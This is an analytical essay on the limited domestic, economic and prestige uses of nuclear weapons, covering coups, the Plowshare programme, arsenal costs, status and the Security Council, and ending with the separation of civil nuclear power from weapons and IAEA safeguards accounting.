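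China has supplied North Korea with food and fuel since long before North Korea had nuclear weapons, because it fears its neighbour's collapse and the arrival of American troops on its border. The weapons may strengthen that motive by making a collapse more frightening. But they also annoyed China enough that it voted for UN sanctions after North Korea's tests.

Russia voted for those sanctions as well, but changed course when it needed help in Ukraine. In March 2024 it blocked the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions, and that June it signed a mutual defence treaty with North Korea. North Korea gained its most useful new patron in decades by supplying conventional military help, first artillery shells and later soldiers.

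## Why arsenals cannot police a population or run an economy

Suppose a ruler has a thousand nuclear warheads, and a million people have gathered in his capital to demand that he resign. He wants them to go home, return to work and stop listening to whoever organised the protest. His arsenal may keep foreign armies out of the country, but it cannot make the protesters do any of this.

Most of the weapons are far too powerful to use against a crowd. A million people, at four per square metre, fill a quarter of a square kilometre. A 100-kiloton warhead would wreck most buildings over about 30 square kilometres, including the palace, the ministries and the homes of the soldiers' families. Some of the missiles could not even hit the capital. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) includes an account of a Ukrainian military study from late 1991, which found that the long-range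 missiles on Ukraine's soil could not hit anything closer than the Urals.

The smallest warheads might destroy little more than a crowded square and the streets around it. But they would kill organisers, bystanders and police informers, and the ruler needs most of these people alive and working. Police can start with a warning and go on to a fine, a night in a cell or a bullet, but there is no mild way to use a nuclear weapon. Nor can it single out one person in a crowd, as a police officer or an AI surveillance camera can.

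Threatening to use the weapons is no more effective. A threat works only if complying makes the target safer. If one protester goes home while the others stay, the chance of an attack hardly changes, and an attack could still kill her at home. She therefore has little reason to obey, however terrible the damage would be. Police, by contrast, can threaten her individually. Suppose they arrest one protester in fifty, and she values protesting at 10 and avoiding prison at 1,000. Her expected loss from the risk of prison is 20, which is more than protesting is worth to her, so she does better to stay at home.

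A city resident might flee if she believed her ruler's nuclear threat, but she has little reason to believe it. Carrying it out would destroy the ruler's own government and much of his tax revenue, and the officers who had to launch the weapon might have relatives in the city.

Rulers have nevertheless destroyed their own towns. The Syrian army flattened much of Hama in 1982, Iraq killed thousands of Kurds with poison gas at Halabja in 1988, and Russian artillery and aircraft left Grozny in ruins in the winter of 1999–2000. A nuclear threat against a distant rebel town is therefore easier to believe than one against the capital. But governments willing to do this already have other weapons for it, and they can stop the shelling when the rebels give in, then send in troops.

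### Coups and crowds in nuclear states

In January 1960, opponents of President de Gaulle's Algeria policy put up barricades in Algiers. One of his ministers suggested, apparently half joking, using France's first atomic device on them, since it was in the Sahara awaiting its test.

The following year, the French bomb became part of a struggle for power. On the night of 21 April 1961, four generals seized Algiers to prevent Algerian independence, and about 25,000 troops soon supported them. At Reggan, far to the south, technicians were preparing France's fourth nuclear test. They had postponed it to 1 May because the device needed more work, but de Gaulle now wanted it done sooner. General Maurice Challe, one of the rebels, telephoned Jean Thiry, the general in charge of the test. According to the physicist Yves Rocard, Challe asked Thiry to keep the bomb for the rebels because it would always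 be useful.

Thiry wavered for about a day before siding with Paris. A heavily guarded but empty convoy served as a decoy while an engineer drove the nuclear components to the test tower in his small Citroën. The bomb exploded at 6.05 a.m. on 25 April with a yield of about one kiloton, instead of the planned 6 to 18.

Writers disagree about how close the rebels came to getting the bomb. Brian Jenkins, an American expert on terrorism, dismissed the story in 2008, but RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) describes a later book of his in which the generals "conceivably might have ended up with a nuclear device". Bruno Tertrais, who reconstructed the episode for the volume he edited with Sokolski, thinks the bomb was never really at risk. Even if the rebels had captured it, they would have had to design a new way to assemble and detonate it before they could use it as a weapon.

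Tertrais concludes that de Gaulle brought the test forward mainly to show that he was in charge, and three men who worked closely with him remembered it that way. But the explosion cannot have defeated the putsch, because the generals had given up about four hours earlier. They had little support in Algeria and even less in France, where de Gaulle had appealed to the public on television.

After Pakistan's 1999 coup, the Carnegie Endowment (1999) predicted that factions in a domestic power struggle would probably fight over a nuclear arsenal, partly because it would symbolise authority. The Soviet coup of August 1991 shows how little authority an arsenal can give those who seize it. On 18 August the plotters cut off President Gorbachev's telephones at his holiday home, and they soon had all three of the portable consoles Soviet leaders had for authorising a nuclear launch. The next morning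 they put the nuclear forces on high alert. An airman stationed near Khabarovsk said that crews loaded nuclear weapons onto his regiment's aircraft for the first time he could remember.

During the Soviet coup of August 1991, tens of thousands of people surrounded the Russian parliament in Moscow, and the army did not storm it. The coup collapsed on 21 August. Its leaders had controlled the world's largest nuclear arsenal, but to clear the crowd they needed a few battalions willing to fire on it.

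In January 1990, during violent unrest in Azerbaijan, Soviet bombers were about to fly nuclear warheads out of an airfield near Baku when unarmed civilians, mostly women, children and old men, blocked the runway. The warheads were no help in clearing it, so the commander fired his aircraft's cannon into the concrete and moved the line of fire towards the crowd until it scattered.

Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet diplomat, tells this story in his chapter of the same volume, relying on an interview a participant gave anonymously in the summer of 1991. A second source confirmed only the outline. There is better evidence that the Soviet government then withdrew tactical nuclear weapons from most of the other republics. Disorder in the country meant that the weapons had to be guarded.

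South Africa's white government had six nuclear bombs by the end of the 1980s. It dismantled them in 1990 and 1991, before the 1994 election, the first in which everyone could vote. It had built them with Soviet and Cuban forces in Angola in mind, and planned to reveal them in an emergency to get Western help. It used police, soldiers and detention without trial against the uprisings in the black townships. Until 1986 it also had the pass laws, which made black South Africans carry identity documents and let the police arrest those who were in an area without permission.

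President F. W. de Klerk said that the bombs had lost their purpose once the Cubans were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. Many people suspect that he also didn't want the African National Congress to inherit them. Neither motive suggests that the bombs helped the government rule the black majority. But South Africa is weaker evidence than Moscow, because de Klerk had decided to negotiate and may not have wanted to keep power by force.

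Nuclear weapons can still affect who holds power at the top of a state. Tertrais argues that the bomb helped de Gaulle bring the French army under civilian control, and that in Pakistan it strengthened the army against the politicians. During China's Cultural Revolution, the party chief of Xinjiang apparently hinted that he might seize the region's nuclear test site. These were struggles among officials and officers, and winning one does not make a population obey.

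Most nuclear states have had serious trouble at home. In June 2023, just after the Wagner mercenary group marched on Moscow, 19FortyFive (2023) wrote that only Britain, Israel, North Korea and India had avoided a violent domestic incident since getting the bomb. Even that list is too long, since the Irish Republican Army tried to kill the British cabinet in 1984. These incidents show only that nuclear weapons do not prevent unrest, not that they cause it.

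### Repression behind a nuclear shield

An arsenal may still help a ruler control his population indirectly, by deterring foreigners from interfering while his police clear protesters from a square. NATO bombed Serbia in the spring of 1999 over its treatment of the Kosovo Albanians, but it never considered bombing Russia over Chechnya later that year. When President Clinton criticised the Chechen war, Boris Yeltsin replied that Clinton seemed to have forgotten that Russia had a full arsenal of nuclear weapons. Sokov thinks the Soviet plotters of 1991 may have had the same idea, and that their alert was a warning to the United States and NATO to stay out.

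But this is protection from foreign intervention, which any nuclear state may get, whether or not it represses its people. The arsenal helps a repressive government only if another country would otherwise have intervened. In June 1989 the Chinese army killed hundreds of people in Beijing, and possibly many more, with rifles and tanks. No foreign government was thinking of invading China to stop the killing, so it is hard to see how nuclear weapons helped the Chinese government.

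A government whose nuclear weapons protect it from foreign intervention still needs other forces to repress its own population. Russia's arsenal presumably gave it this protection during the first Chechen war, which began in 1994, but its army withdrew in defeat in 1996 from a region of about a million people. An assessment that lists repression as a separate use of nuclear weapons therefore counts the benefit of deterrence twice.

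Other countries might also prop up a nuclear-armed government because they fear what would happen to its weapons if it fell. This would be a separate benefit of having the weapons, but not a reliable one. In 1991 the American government worried a great deal about Soviet warheads and paid to help secure and dismantle them, but it did not save the Soviet Union.

### Nuclear explosives as tools

The most direct attempt to make nuclear weapons productive was to use them as a cheap source of energy for digging and mining. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*, the US Atomic Energy Commission published the prices it expected to charge companies in 1964. A 10-kiloton explosive would cost $350,000 and a two-megaton one $600,000. The larger device was two hundred times as powerful for less than twice the price, or about 30 cents per ton of TNT equivalent.

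The US Atomic Energy Commission set up the Plowshare programme in 1957 to find peaceful uses for nuclear explosions. Its planners hoped to blast out harbours, canals and railway cuttings, release oil from shale and break up the rock around natural gas deposits. Between December 1961 and May 1973 they carried out 27 tests with 35 explosions. Many of the tests were meant to develop better explosives, and only three were industrial experiments with private companies.

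Nuclear explosives could dig, but none of the construction projects planned around them went ahead. In July 1962 the Sedan test in Nevada moved about 12 million tons of earth and left a crater 390 metres wide and nearly 100 metres deep. The Atomic Energy Commission gave up its plans for a harbour in Alaska and a cutting through California's Bristol Mountains that would have carried a railway and a motorway. The largest proposal was a new canal between the Atlantic and the Pacific. In 1970 a presidential commission advised the government not to base any decision about the canal on nuclear digging.

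Radioactive fallout was a major obstacle to nuclear excavation. *The Nuclear Testing Program*, a history of American tests, attributes the end of such work to the realisation that the public would not accept any level of radioactivity. Cost mattered too. According to the Department of Energy's history, the planners were generally confident that they could complete the projects safely, but less confident that they could do so more cheaply than by ordinary methods.

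Natural gas looked more promising. In December 1967 the Gasbuggy test set off a 29-kiloton explosion under New Mexico to crack rock that held gas too tightly for normal wells. Production rose to six to eight times its previous rate, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program*, but the gas was of poor quality and contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The later tests produced less tritium, but people still did not want the gas, even though the expected dose to the public was under one per cent of natural background radiation, according to Nordyke (1998) in *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*.

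A fact sheet from the Nevada National Security Site (2023) states that there were no radioactive releases because the rock contained all the radioactive material. That can be true only of the explosions themselves, since producing the gas brought tritium to the surface. In 1970 a federal court considered whether the commission could burn off gas from the second test, Rulison, and ruled that the radiation would be within legal standards.

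The gas tests also lost money. By 1974 they had cost about $82 million, and officials estimated that 25 years of production would recover only 15 to 40 per cent of that. The government at first asked companies to pay half the field costs of industrial experiments, but after Gasbuggy it asked for 90 per cent, which discouraged many of them. Engineers were meanwhile developing hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid and leaves no tritium in the gas. The Plowshare program ended in June 1975.

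The Soviet government did not have to please voters or shareholders, and its programme was much larger.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Period of explosions | 1961–1973 | 1965–1988 |
| Tests | 27 | 122 |
| Explosive devices | 35 | 128 |
| Main uses tried | Digging; releasing natural gas | Mapping deep rock; storage caverns; oil and gas production |
| Regular industrial use | None | Mapping deep rock; storage caverns |
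| Why it ended | Cost, public opposition, little support in Congress | Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing |

Nuclear explosives have been useful for some economic purposes. Over half of the Soviet explosions either sent shock waves through the ground so that geologists could study the deep structure of the Earth's crust, or hollowed out caverns in salt to store gas condensate, a liquid that comes up with natural gas. Nuclear explosions also closed four runaway gas wells that no other method available in the Soviet Union had been able to close, though a fifth attempt failed.

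The other results were less encouraging. Almost half of the salt caverns at two sites failed, and leaking water was a serious problem. A plan for a canal to carry water from the Pechora river to the Kama lost support after the sides of a test crater slumped in 1971, showing that the ground along much of the route was unsuitable. Radioactive gas escaped at 26 sites. Nordyke, a former director at Livermore, the laboratory that led Plowshare, thinks some of the Soviet uses paid for themselves. But the Russian authorities have released few figures, and Soviet prices were a poor guide to real costs.

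Nordyke takes his main economic objection to nuclear explosives from James Schlesinger, who joined the Atomic Energy Commission in 1971. Schlesinger argued that a technology must be widely used to matter to an economy, and that wide use of nuclear explosives would leave radioactive waste buried in many places. Russia has more than a hundred such sites, which somebody will have to monitor indefinitely. Sealing four gas wells was valuable to the company that owned them, but it does not make nuclear explosives a general-purpose technology like electricity.

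A country can also learn about weapons from a peaceful nuclear explosion. Soviet officials attacked Plowshare in 1958 as a cover for weapons tests, and India called its first nuclear test, in 1974, a peaceful explosion. The 1996 test-ban treaty therefore makes no exception for civil explosions. It will prohibit them if it ever enters into force, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*.

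### What arsenals cost and what they earn

The United States publishes unusually detailed estimates of what its nuclear forces cost. In April 2025, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that they would cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, or about $95 billion a year.

| Purpose | Cost, 2025–2034 |
|---|---|
| Operating and supporting the forces | $357 billion |
| New missiles, submarines, bombers and the weapons they carry | $309 billion |
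| Command, communications and early-warning systems | $79 billion |
| Weapons laboratories and factories | $72 billion |
| Allowance for overruns | $129 billion |

The yearly average is roughly $26 million for each of the 3,700 warheads in the American stockpile. Most of the money goes on the submarines, aircraft, missiles and people needed to keep the warheads ready, so scrapping a few hundred old bombs would save much less than $26 million a year for each one.

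There is no official total for what the nine nuclear states spend on their arsenals. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, an advocacy group, estimated that they spent about $100 billion in 2024, more than half of it in the United States. Its American figure is lower than the budget office's average, partly because the budget office's projection covered later, more expensive years and allowed for overruns. Any world total is a rough guess because countries such as China and North Korea are secretive. Spending is unlikely to fall soon, since SIPRI found that all nine states were still modernising their arsenals in 2025.

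Spending on nuclear weapons pays wages, and governments get some of the money back in tax, as they do with almost anything they buy. Suppose a government spends 100 on a bridge and 100 on a missile, and recovers 25 of each in tax from the workers and suppliers. If the bridge then carries goods for decades and adds 8 a year to the country's output, the government collects perhaps another 2 a year in tax. The missile stays in its silo, and the government has to keep paying to guard it.

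A missile produces nothing, but it may still be worth buying, as a good lock may be for a factory owner. A government could save money if an arsenal let it keep a smaller army, as President Eisenhower hoped in the 1950s. But the government cannot easily charge people for the protection, because nuclear deterrence covers everyone in the country whether or not they pay. It has to fund the arsenal from taxes on other activity.

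Nuclear weapons also have few foreign customers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its five nuclear-armed members from transferring them to anyone. A state could in principle charge for its protection, and South Korea has promised about $1.1 billion for 2026 towards the cost of the American forces on its territory. But that money pays for conventional forces and their bases, and it is little more than one per cent of the yearly cost of the American arsenal.

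Research on nuclear weapons has had useful by-products, especially in computing, because the laboratories needed fast machines and bought them early. It is hard to say how much of this would have happened anyway, or what the same scientists would have achieved with the money in civilian work. The warheads themselves have raised a substantial sum once, between 1993 and 2013, when Russia sold the United States some $17 billion of reactor fuel made from the uranium in about 20,000 dismantled warheads.

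## Status and diplomatic prestige from nuclear weapons

Some governments have wanted nuclear weapons because they expected them to raise their country's standing abroad. Saddam Hussein had this motive, according to his CIA interviewer, and Britain and France kept most of their arsenals after the Cold War partly for the same reason, as the Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines* recounts. Prestige is attractive because a country can seek it without threatening anyone. But the evidence that leaders hoped for prestige is much stronger than the evidence that they gained it.

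### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

The political scientist O'Neill (2006), in *Nuclear Weapons and National Prestige*, defined prestige more narrowly than everyday speech does, where it means much the same as a good reputation. A country has prestige in this narrower sense when the members of a group generally believe that it has some desirable quality, and this belief gives it perceived power in the group. The Institute for Advanced Study article distinguishes prestige from quality and reputation. A country has quality if it is accomplished, a reputation if others think it is accomplished, and prestige if each of them thinks that the rest think so.

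Suppose ten governments are choosing the head of a new organisation, and each wants to back the winner. All ten privately prefer the Norwegian candidate, but each assumes the other nine admire the French one, so they elect the French candidate. France wins because it has prestige, which depends on what governments believe others admire, even though Norway has the better reputation. O'Neill argued that prestige matters most in situations like this, where people want to join the side that others are joining.

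Prestige differs from both fear and influence. A Japanese family sheltering from a North Korean missile test fears North Korea but may also despise it. Influence means changing what others do. A country can buy it with aid without being admired, and other countries may ignore the advice of one they admire.

A nuclear test is a good source of prestige because nobody can mistake it and everyone knows that everyone else has heard about it. By contrast, if a country raises its literacy rate from 71 to 74 per cent, foreigners may not notice, and those who do can't be sure that anyone else has. The Institute for Advanced Study article found in historical studies that overseas colonies, aircraft carriers, supersonic airliners and the first ascent of Everest brought countries prestige in the same way as nuclear tests.

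However, crossing a clear line brings a state prestige only if people admire what it has achieved. A public test of a nerve gas would be just as unmistakable as a nuclear test, but it would bring disgrace. People may not admire nuclear weapons either, given the taboo on using them.

### Prestige as a reason to build the bomb

Most American officials and scholars once thought that states build nuclear weapons when they face a serious military threat and have no other way to counter it. *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) adds two other explanations. In the first, scientists, officers or politicians push for the bomb because it serves their own careers and budgets. In the second, which Sagan called the norms model, leaders want the bomb because they believe a modern or powerful state ought to have one. He compared this with national airlines, which Malawi and Nepal set up because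 their leaders thought a modern state should have one, not because they were a cheap way to travel.

France is Sagan's main example. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France started secret weapons research in December 1954, and the defence ministry agreed to pay for a prototype in May 1955. Both decisions came before the humiliation of Suez in 1956, the usual explanation for why France wanted the bomb. Britain already had nuclear weapons in 1956 and still had to leave Suez. Sagan also listed seven other European countries that could have built a bomb, including West Germany, Italy and Sweden. All of them had reason to fear the Soviet Union and to doubt American protection, yet only France built one.

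De Gaulle's remarks fit the prestige explanation. When a strategist sent him a book on French nuclear doctrine, he replied that the only important issue was "Will France remain France?" His government also insisted that French missiles should be able to strike in every direction, which made little sense as a defence against the Soviet Union but suited a country that wanted to look independent of everybody.

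Barnhart (2013) found that states are more willing to make sacrifices for prestige after a public humiliation, because they want to limit the influence they lose when others think less of them. The study covered the scramble for Africa and the Cold War arms race, but France also fits the pattern, since Mendès France made his decision seven months after the French army's defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam.

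The comparison with other European countries is less clear-cut than Sagan made it. West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, and Sweden worked on one for years before giving up. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* compared several countries and concluded that norms and domestic politics matter but that security concerns lie behind both. In France the motives are hard to separate, because a country that does not trust its protector wants its own weapons for safety, and not needing a protector also adds to its prestige. Prestige was clearly a serious motive for de Gaulle, but probably not the only one.

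### The Security Council

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China got their permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council because they were on the winning side in the Second World War. The UN Charter gave them the seats on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the United States carried out the first nuclear test. The other four got nuclear weapons between four and nineteen years later. The overlap between the permanent members and the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepts as nuclear powers therefore does not show that nuclear weapons bring status, though people who believe they do often cite it.

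China is the only case in which the bomb came before the permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Chiang Kai-shek's government kept China's seat after fleeing to Taiwan in 1949. The Communist government in Beijing tested a bomb in October 1964 but did not take over the seat until October 1971. The test does not seem to have impressed other governments, because Beijing's support in the General Assembly did not keep growing. The vote on seating Beijing was tied at 47 to 47 in 1965, but Beijing lost by 44 to 58 in 1968. It won by 76 to 35 in 1971, a few months after Henry Kissinger's secret visit had shown that the United States wanted better relations. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, the five governments with the bomb were not the same as the five with permanent seats, because Taipei still held China's.

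Nuclear weapons might help a declining power keep its place, but Britain and France don't need them to keep their permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Both have smaller economies than Germany or Japan, and critics regularly ask why they should have permanent seats. But removing either country would require amending the UN Charter, and all five permanent members must ratify any amendment, so each could block its own removal.

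No state that built nuclear weapons after China has won a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. India, Japan, Germany and Brazil have campaigned together for permanent seats since 2004, and India, the only one of the four with nuclear weapons, has got no further than the others. In 1996, 22 years after it exploded a nuclear device, India lost an election for a temporary seat to Japan by 142 votes to 40. India had just blocked agreement on the nuclear test-ban treaty, which probably hurt its chances.

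### India, Pakistan and North Korea

India is the best example of a newcomer that won acceptance. In May 1998 it carried out five nuclear tests and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. The Security Council condemned the tests, and the United States and Japan imposed sanctions. In 2005 President George W. Bush offered India civil nuclear trade, and Congress changed American law the next year to permit it. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that control exports of nuclear material and equipment, exempted India from its rules, and India and the United States signed their agreement.

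Hamidi (2025), in *The Puzzle of Nuclear Status*, uses India's case to distinguish nuclear capability, the technology a state has, from nuclear status, whether others recognise it as a nuclear state. India's capability changed little in 2008, but its status rose a great deal. Indian diplomats had stopped attacking the nuclear order as unjust and begun to describe India as a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology.

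India's nuclear weapons probably did not win it the 2008 exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules. Supplier countries had set up the group in response to India's 1974 test and then cut India off from most nuclear trade, so the exemption largely restored trade that India had lost because of its weapons programme. India also had to put more of its civil reactors under inspection and keep its promise not to test again. The United States wanted a partner with a fast-growing economy on China's southern border, and India would have been one even without nuclear weapons.

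Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in the same month as India and faced similar sanctions, but the United States refused its request for a nuclear deal like India's. Pakistan had a smaller economy than India, and its best-known nuclear scientist, A. Q. Khan, had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan's relations with Washington did improve after September 2001, because the United States needed its help in Afghanistan.

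North Korea has gained even less. It announced that it had nuclear weapons in February 2005, about twenty months before its first test, which suggests that it wanted recognition as well as protection. Kim Jong Un later got summits with an American president, but many governments still refuse to call his country a nuclear power. Mishra (2020) pointed out in *Toward a Nuclear Recognition Threshold* that international law has no clear standard for when North Korea joins India, Pakistan and Israel as a nuclear state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Mishra worried that the United States might accidentally grant that status just by negotiating.

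Iran and Israel have both treated nuclear status as separate from nuclear capability. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad declared Iran a nuclear state in 2006 and again in 2010, though it had no bomb. Israel has had nuclear weapons for decades and evidently gets what it wants from them without ever having asked for recognition as a nuclear state.

Germany and Japan have high standing without nuclear weapons. Both belong to the G7 group of rich democracies, and Germany negotiated the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran alongside the five permanent members of the Security Council. They are imperfect examples because both rely on American nuclear protection. Japan may even benefit from not building a bomb. O'Neill noted that a country can sometimes demonstrate an ability better by not using it, and Japan is widely known to have the plutonium, rockets and engineers to build one.

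### Counting embassies

Researchers have tried to measure a state's standing by whether other states recognise it and open embassies there. Embassies cost money, so a government has to choose which countries deserve one.

Gartzke and Jo's *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes* (2009) found that other states were more likely to recognise states with nuclear weapons. The coefficient for nuclear weapons was 0.168, five times its standard error of 0.033, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. Another team reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same figure, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test the explanation for the result.

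Large, advanced countries attract embassies anyway and are also the most able to build a bomb, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of nuclear weapons. Gartzke and Jo first estimated how likely each state was to acquire the weapons, then used that estimate to work out their effect. The method gives the right answer only if the factors behind the estimate affect diplomatic recognition solely through nuclear weapons. That is a strong assumption, since an industrial base that makes a bomb easier to build also gives other countries a reason to open an embassy.

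In *The Making of International Status*, the political scientist Marina Duque also measured status by embassies, but analysed them as a network and reached a different conclusion. According to a review by Krakowski, the book finds that states rarely rise in status by building nuclear weapons, and that closeness to the Western countries at the centre of the network matters much more. In an earlier article, *Recognizing International Status* (2018), Duque likened status to membership of a club that admits those who follow its rules.

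China shows how an embassy count could overstate the prestige that nuclear weapons bring. The number of governments that recognised Beijing roughly doubled in the twelve years after its 1964 test. But France had recognised it nine months before the test, and many of the others did so only after it entered the United Nations and Richard Nixon visited. Kinne (2014) argued in *Dependent Diplomacy* that states often decide where to send diplomats by watching what their partners do, so one change in American policy can lead to dozens of new embassies for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons.

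Bustamante goes further than Duque in *The Myth of Nuclear Prestige*, arguing that the world never accepted the bomb as a status symbol because too many countries opposed it from the start and the superpowers gave conflicting accounts of what it meant. Bustamante supports this with a history of 1945 to 1968 and an analysis of the language in speeches to the UN General Assembly from 1946 to 2020. The speeches are good evidence of what governments will say in public, but a diplomat who denounces nuclear weapons in a speech can still give nuclear powers priority in practice.

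Nuclear-armed states may feel more prestige than others grant them. Pomeroy, in *How the Bomb Shapes Leaders*, searched American foreign-policy records from the Truman to the Reagan years for words that tend to appear in similar contexts. In preliminary results, officials showed a greater sense of American power and a slightly greater sense of prestige when discussing nuclear weapons than when discussing conventional ones, but no greater sense of security. Some of these differences may arise because the two kinds of weapon come up in different situations.

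Duque's result fits the histories of individual countries better than Gartzke and Jo's does. India gained standing after its tests, but Pakistan and North Korea gained little. An average across all nuclear states can hide this difference because it includes five that were already great powers.

### What prestige can buy

*Nuclear Weapons as the Currency of Power* compares the way governments treat nuclear weapons with the way people treat money. If the comparison held fully, a state could exchange the prestige of its arsenal for votes, trade or allies. Baldwin's objection to political currencies also applies here. A shopkeeper accepts a stranger's money because other people will accept it from him, but a government that admires India's bomb can't pass that admiration on to anyone.

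Prestige should be most useful for attracting supporters who want to be on the winning side, but there is little sign that nuclear weapons have attracted many. India, for example, lost heavily to Japan in the 1996 vote for a UN Security Council seat. The prestige that nuclear weapons bring at home does not last long. Crowds celebrated India's tests in May 1998, but that November the governing party lost state elections in Delhi and Rajasthan, and many people blamed the defeats on high onion prices.

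Beaumont (2024) asks why states compete for status when the international rewards are so fleeting. Part of the answer may be that particular people inside the country benefit. Building a nuclear weapon can greatly advance its builders' careers, even if it does little for the country's rank. A research memo from the Stanton Foundation describes how the heads of Pakistan's two rival nuclear organisations, Munir Ahmad Khan and A. Q. Khan, fought over money, patronage and prestige. They and their political allies also persuaded Pakistanis that the country could not survive without the bomb.

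### How treaties change the value

Sagan argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty changed what governments admire. In the 1960s, a country that tested a bomb was joining "the nuclear club". By the 1990s, belonging to the treaty was the respectable choice, and a new nuclear state would be grouped with Iraq and North Korea.

In July 1990, while Ukraine was still part of the Soviet Union, its parliament voted 355 to 4 for a declaration of sovereignty that renounced nuclear weapons, largely to set the country apart from Moscow. Public support for keeping the weapons then rose from 18 per cent in May 1992 to as much as 45 per cent in the summer of 1993. Officials who wanted to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty replied that giving up the weapons would do more for Ukraine's standing than keeping them. Western money and pressure mattered at least as much as standing. But Sagan thought the treaty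 made the money easier to accept, because Ukraine could say it was keeping an international commitment rather than selling its weapons to a foreign power.

Miller, Cramer and colleagues similarly argue that status in general depends on whether other governments see a country as following international norms, as well as on its strength. That would help explain why India's standing rose when it presented itself as a responsible power.

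The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives five states a legal distinction that no others can earn, because it reserves the title of nuclear-weapon state for countries that exploded a device before 1 January 1967. Indian officials called this "nuclear apartheid". Hamidi thinks the division created resentments that still drive states like Iran to demand recognition. Pressure on such states can make matters worse, according to the Institute for Advanced Study article, because defying a great power also brings prestige.

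In 1996, Sagan suggested weakening the link between nuclear weapons and prestige by offering Japan, Germany and India permanent seats on the UN Security Council on condition that they stayed non-nuclear under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India's nuclear tests two years later ended that possibility for India.

The 2017 prohibition treaty makes no exception for the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. When 122 governments voted to adopt it, each could see how many others disapproved of owning the bomb, and prestige depends on that kind of public knowledge. But the nuclear-armed states and nearly all of America's allies stayed away, and nuclear governments care most about the opinions of these states. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, note that the American government has tried to discredit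 the treaty with its own public, most of whom favour disarmament. Washington evidently thought the ban could do some harm, although it may have worried less about prestige than about whether its allies would go on accepting nuclear protection.

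## Civil nuclear power can be fenced off from weapons more easily than civil AI

The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its members from building nuclear weapons but promises them access to nuclear power. The two uses share a good deal of equipment, yet 24 of the 31 countries with working power reactors in 2025 had no nuclear weapons. Nine states have the weapons, and two of those, Israel and North Korea, have no power reactors.

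Separability is how well people can distinguish and separate a technology's civil and military uses. When it is high, governments can restrict the weapon without giving up the civil benefits. Nuclear technology is less separable than its record suggests, but AI is probably even less separable.

### What reactors and bombs share

Reactors and bombs both release energy by splitting atoms in a chain reaction. Most power reactors do this slowly, in fuel that is 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, the kind of uranium that splits easily. Fuel of that grade cannot explode like a bomb, and weapons designers generally want about 90 per cent uranium-235. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent, so an enrichment plant has to remove most of the other, slightly heavier atoms. The same kind of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

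Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. Suppose a plant starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of them uranium-235, and loses none of the seven.

| Grade | Share of uranium-235 | Atoms left |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 0.7% | 1,000 |
| Typical reactor fuel | 4% | 175 |
| Upper limit of low-enriched uranium | 20% | 35 |
| Iran's most enriched stock | 60% | about 12 |
| Weapons grade | 90% | about 8 |

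Starting with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, an enrichment plant removes 825 to reach reactor grade and only about 167 more to reach weapons grade. By the standard measure of enrichment effort, a country that has made reactor fuel has already done between two thirds and three quarters of the work needed for weapons-grade uranium. At 60 per cent enrichment, it has done nearly all of it. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to that level therefore caused alarm before the strikes of June 2025, although Iran said its programme was peaceful.

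The other bomb material, plutonium, forms inside any uranium-fuelled reactor. It makes up about 1 per cent of the spent fuel and is mixed with highly radioactive waste, so nobody can put it in a weapon until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, see "hard lines" between peaceful and military nuclear use, because power stations need neither reprocessing nor bomb-grade uranium. They are right that a country can run power reactors for decades without either, and a country that buys its fuel abroad doesn't need an enrichment plant. But they are wrong to add that reprocessing and bomb-grade uranium have no peaceful purpose. France reprocesses spent fuel and puts the plutonium into new fuel, and some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium.

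Bomb material can also become fuel. Under the Megatons to Megawatts programme, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from old warheads and sold it to the United States as fuel until 2013. For much of the programme, this fuel supplied about a tenth of American electricity. Anyone who wanted to turn it back into bomb material would have had to enrich it again.

### How inspectors keep count

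The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, checks that civil material stays civil, largely by bookkeeping. For each site and period, its inspectors compare the operator's records with their own measurements:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 1,000 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 500 and ships 480, it should have 1,020 left. If inspectors find 1,015, five kilograms are unaccounted for. Somebody may have taken them, but they may also be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off.

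The IAEA uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the rough amount from which a country might make one bomb. Inspectors can track this material fairly easily at a power station, where the fuel comes in large sealed assemblies that they can count. Tracking is much harder at a plant that handles material as liquid or powder. If a large reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and swabs that pick up traces of material.

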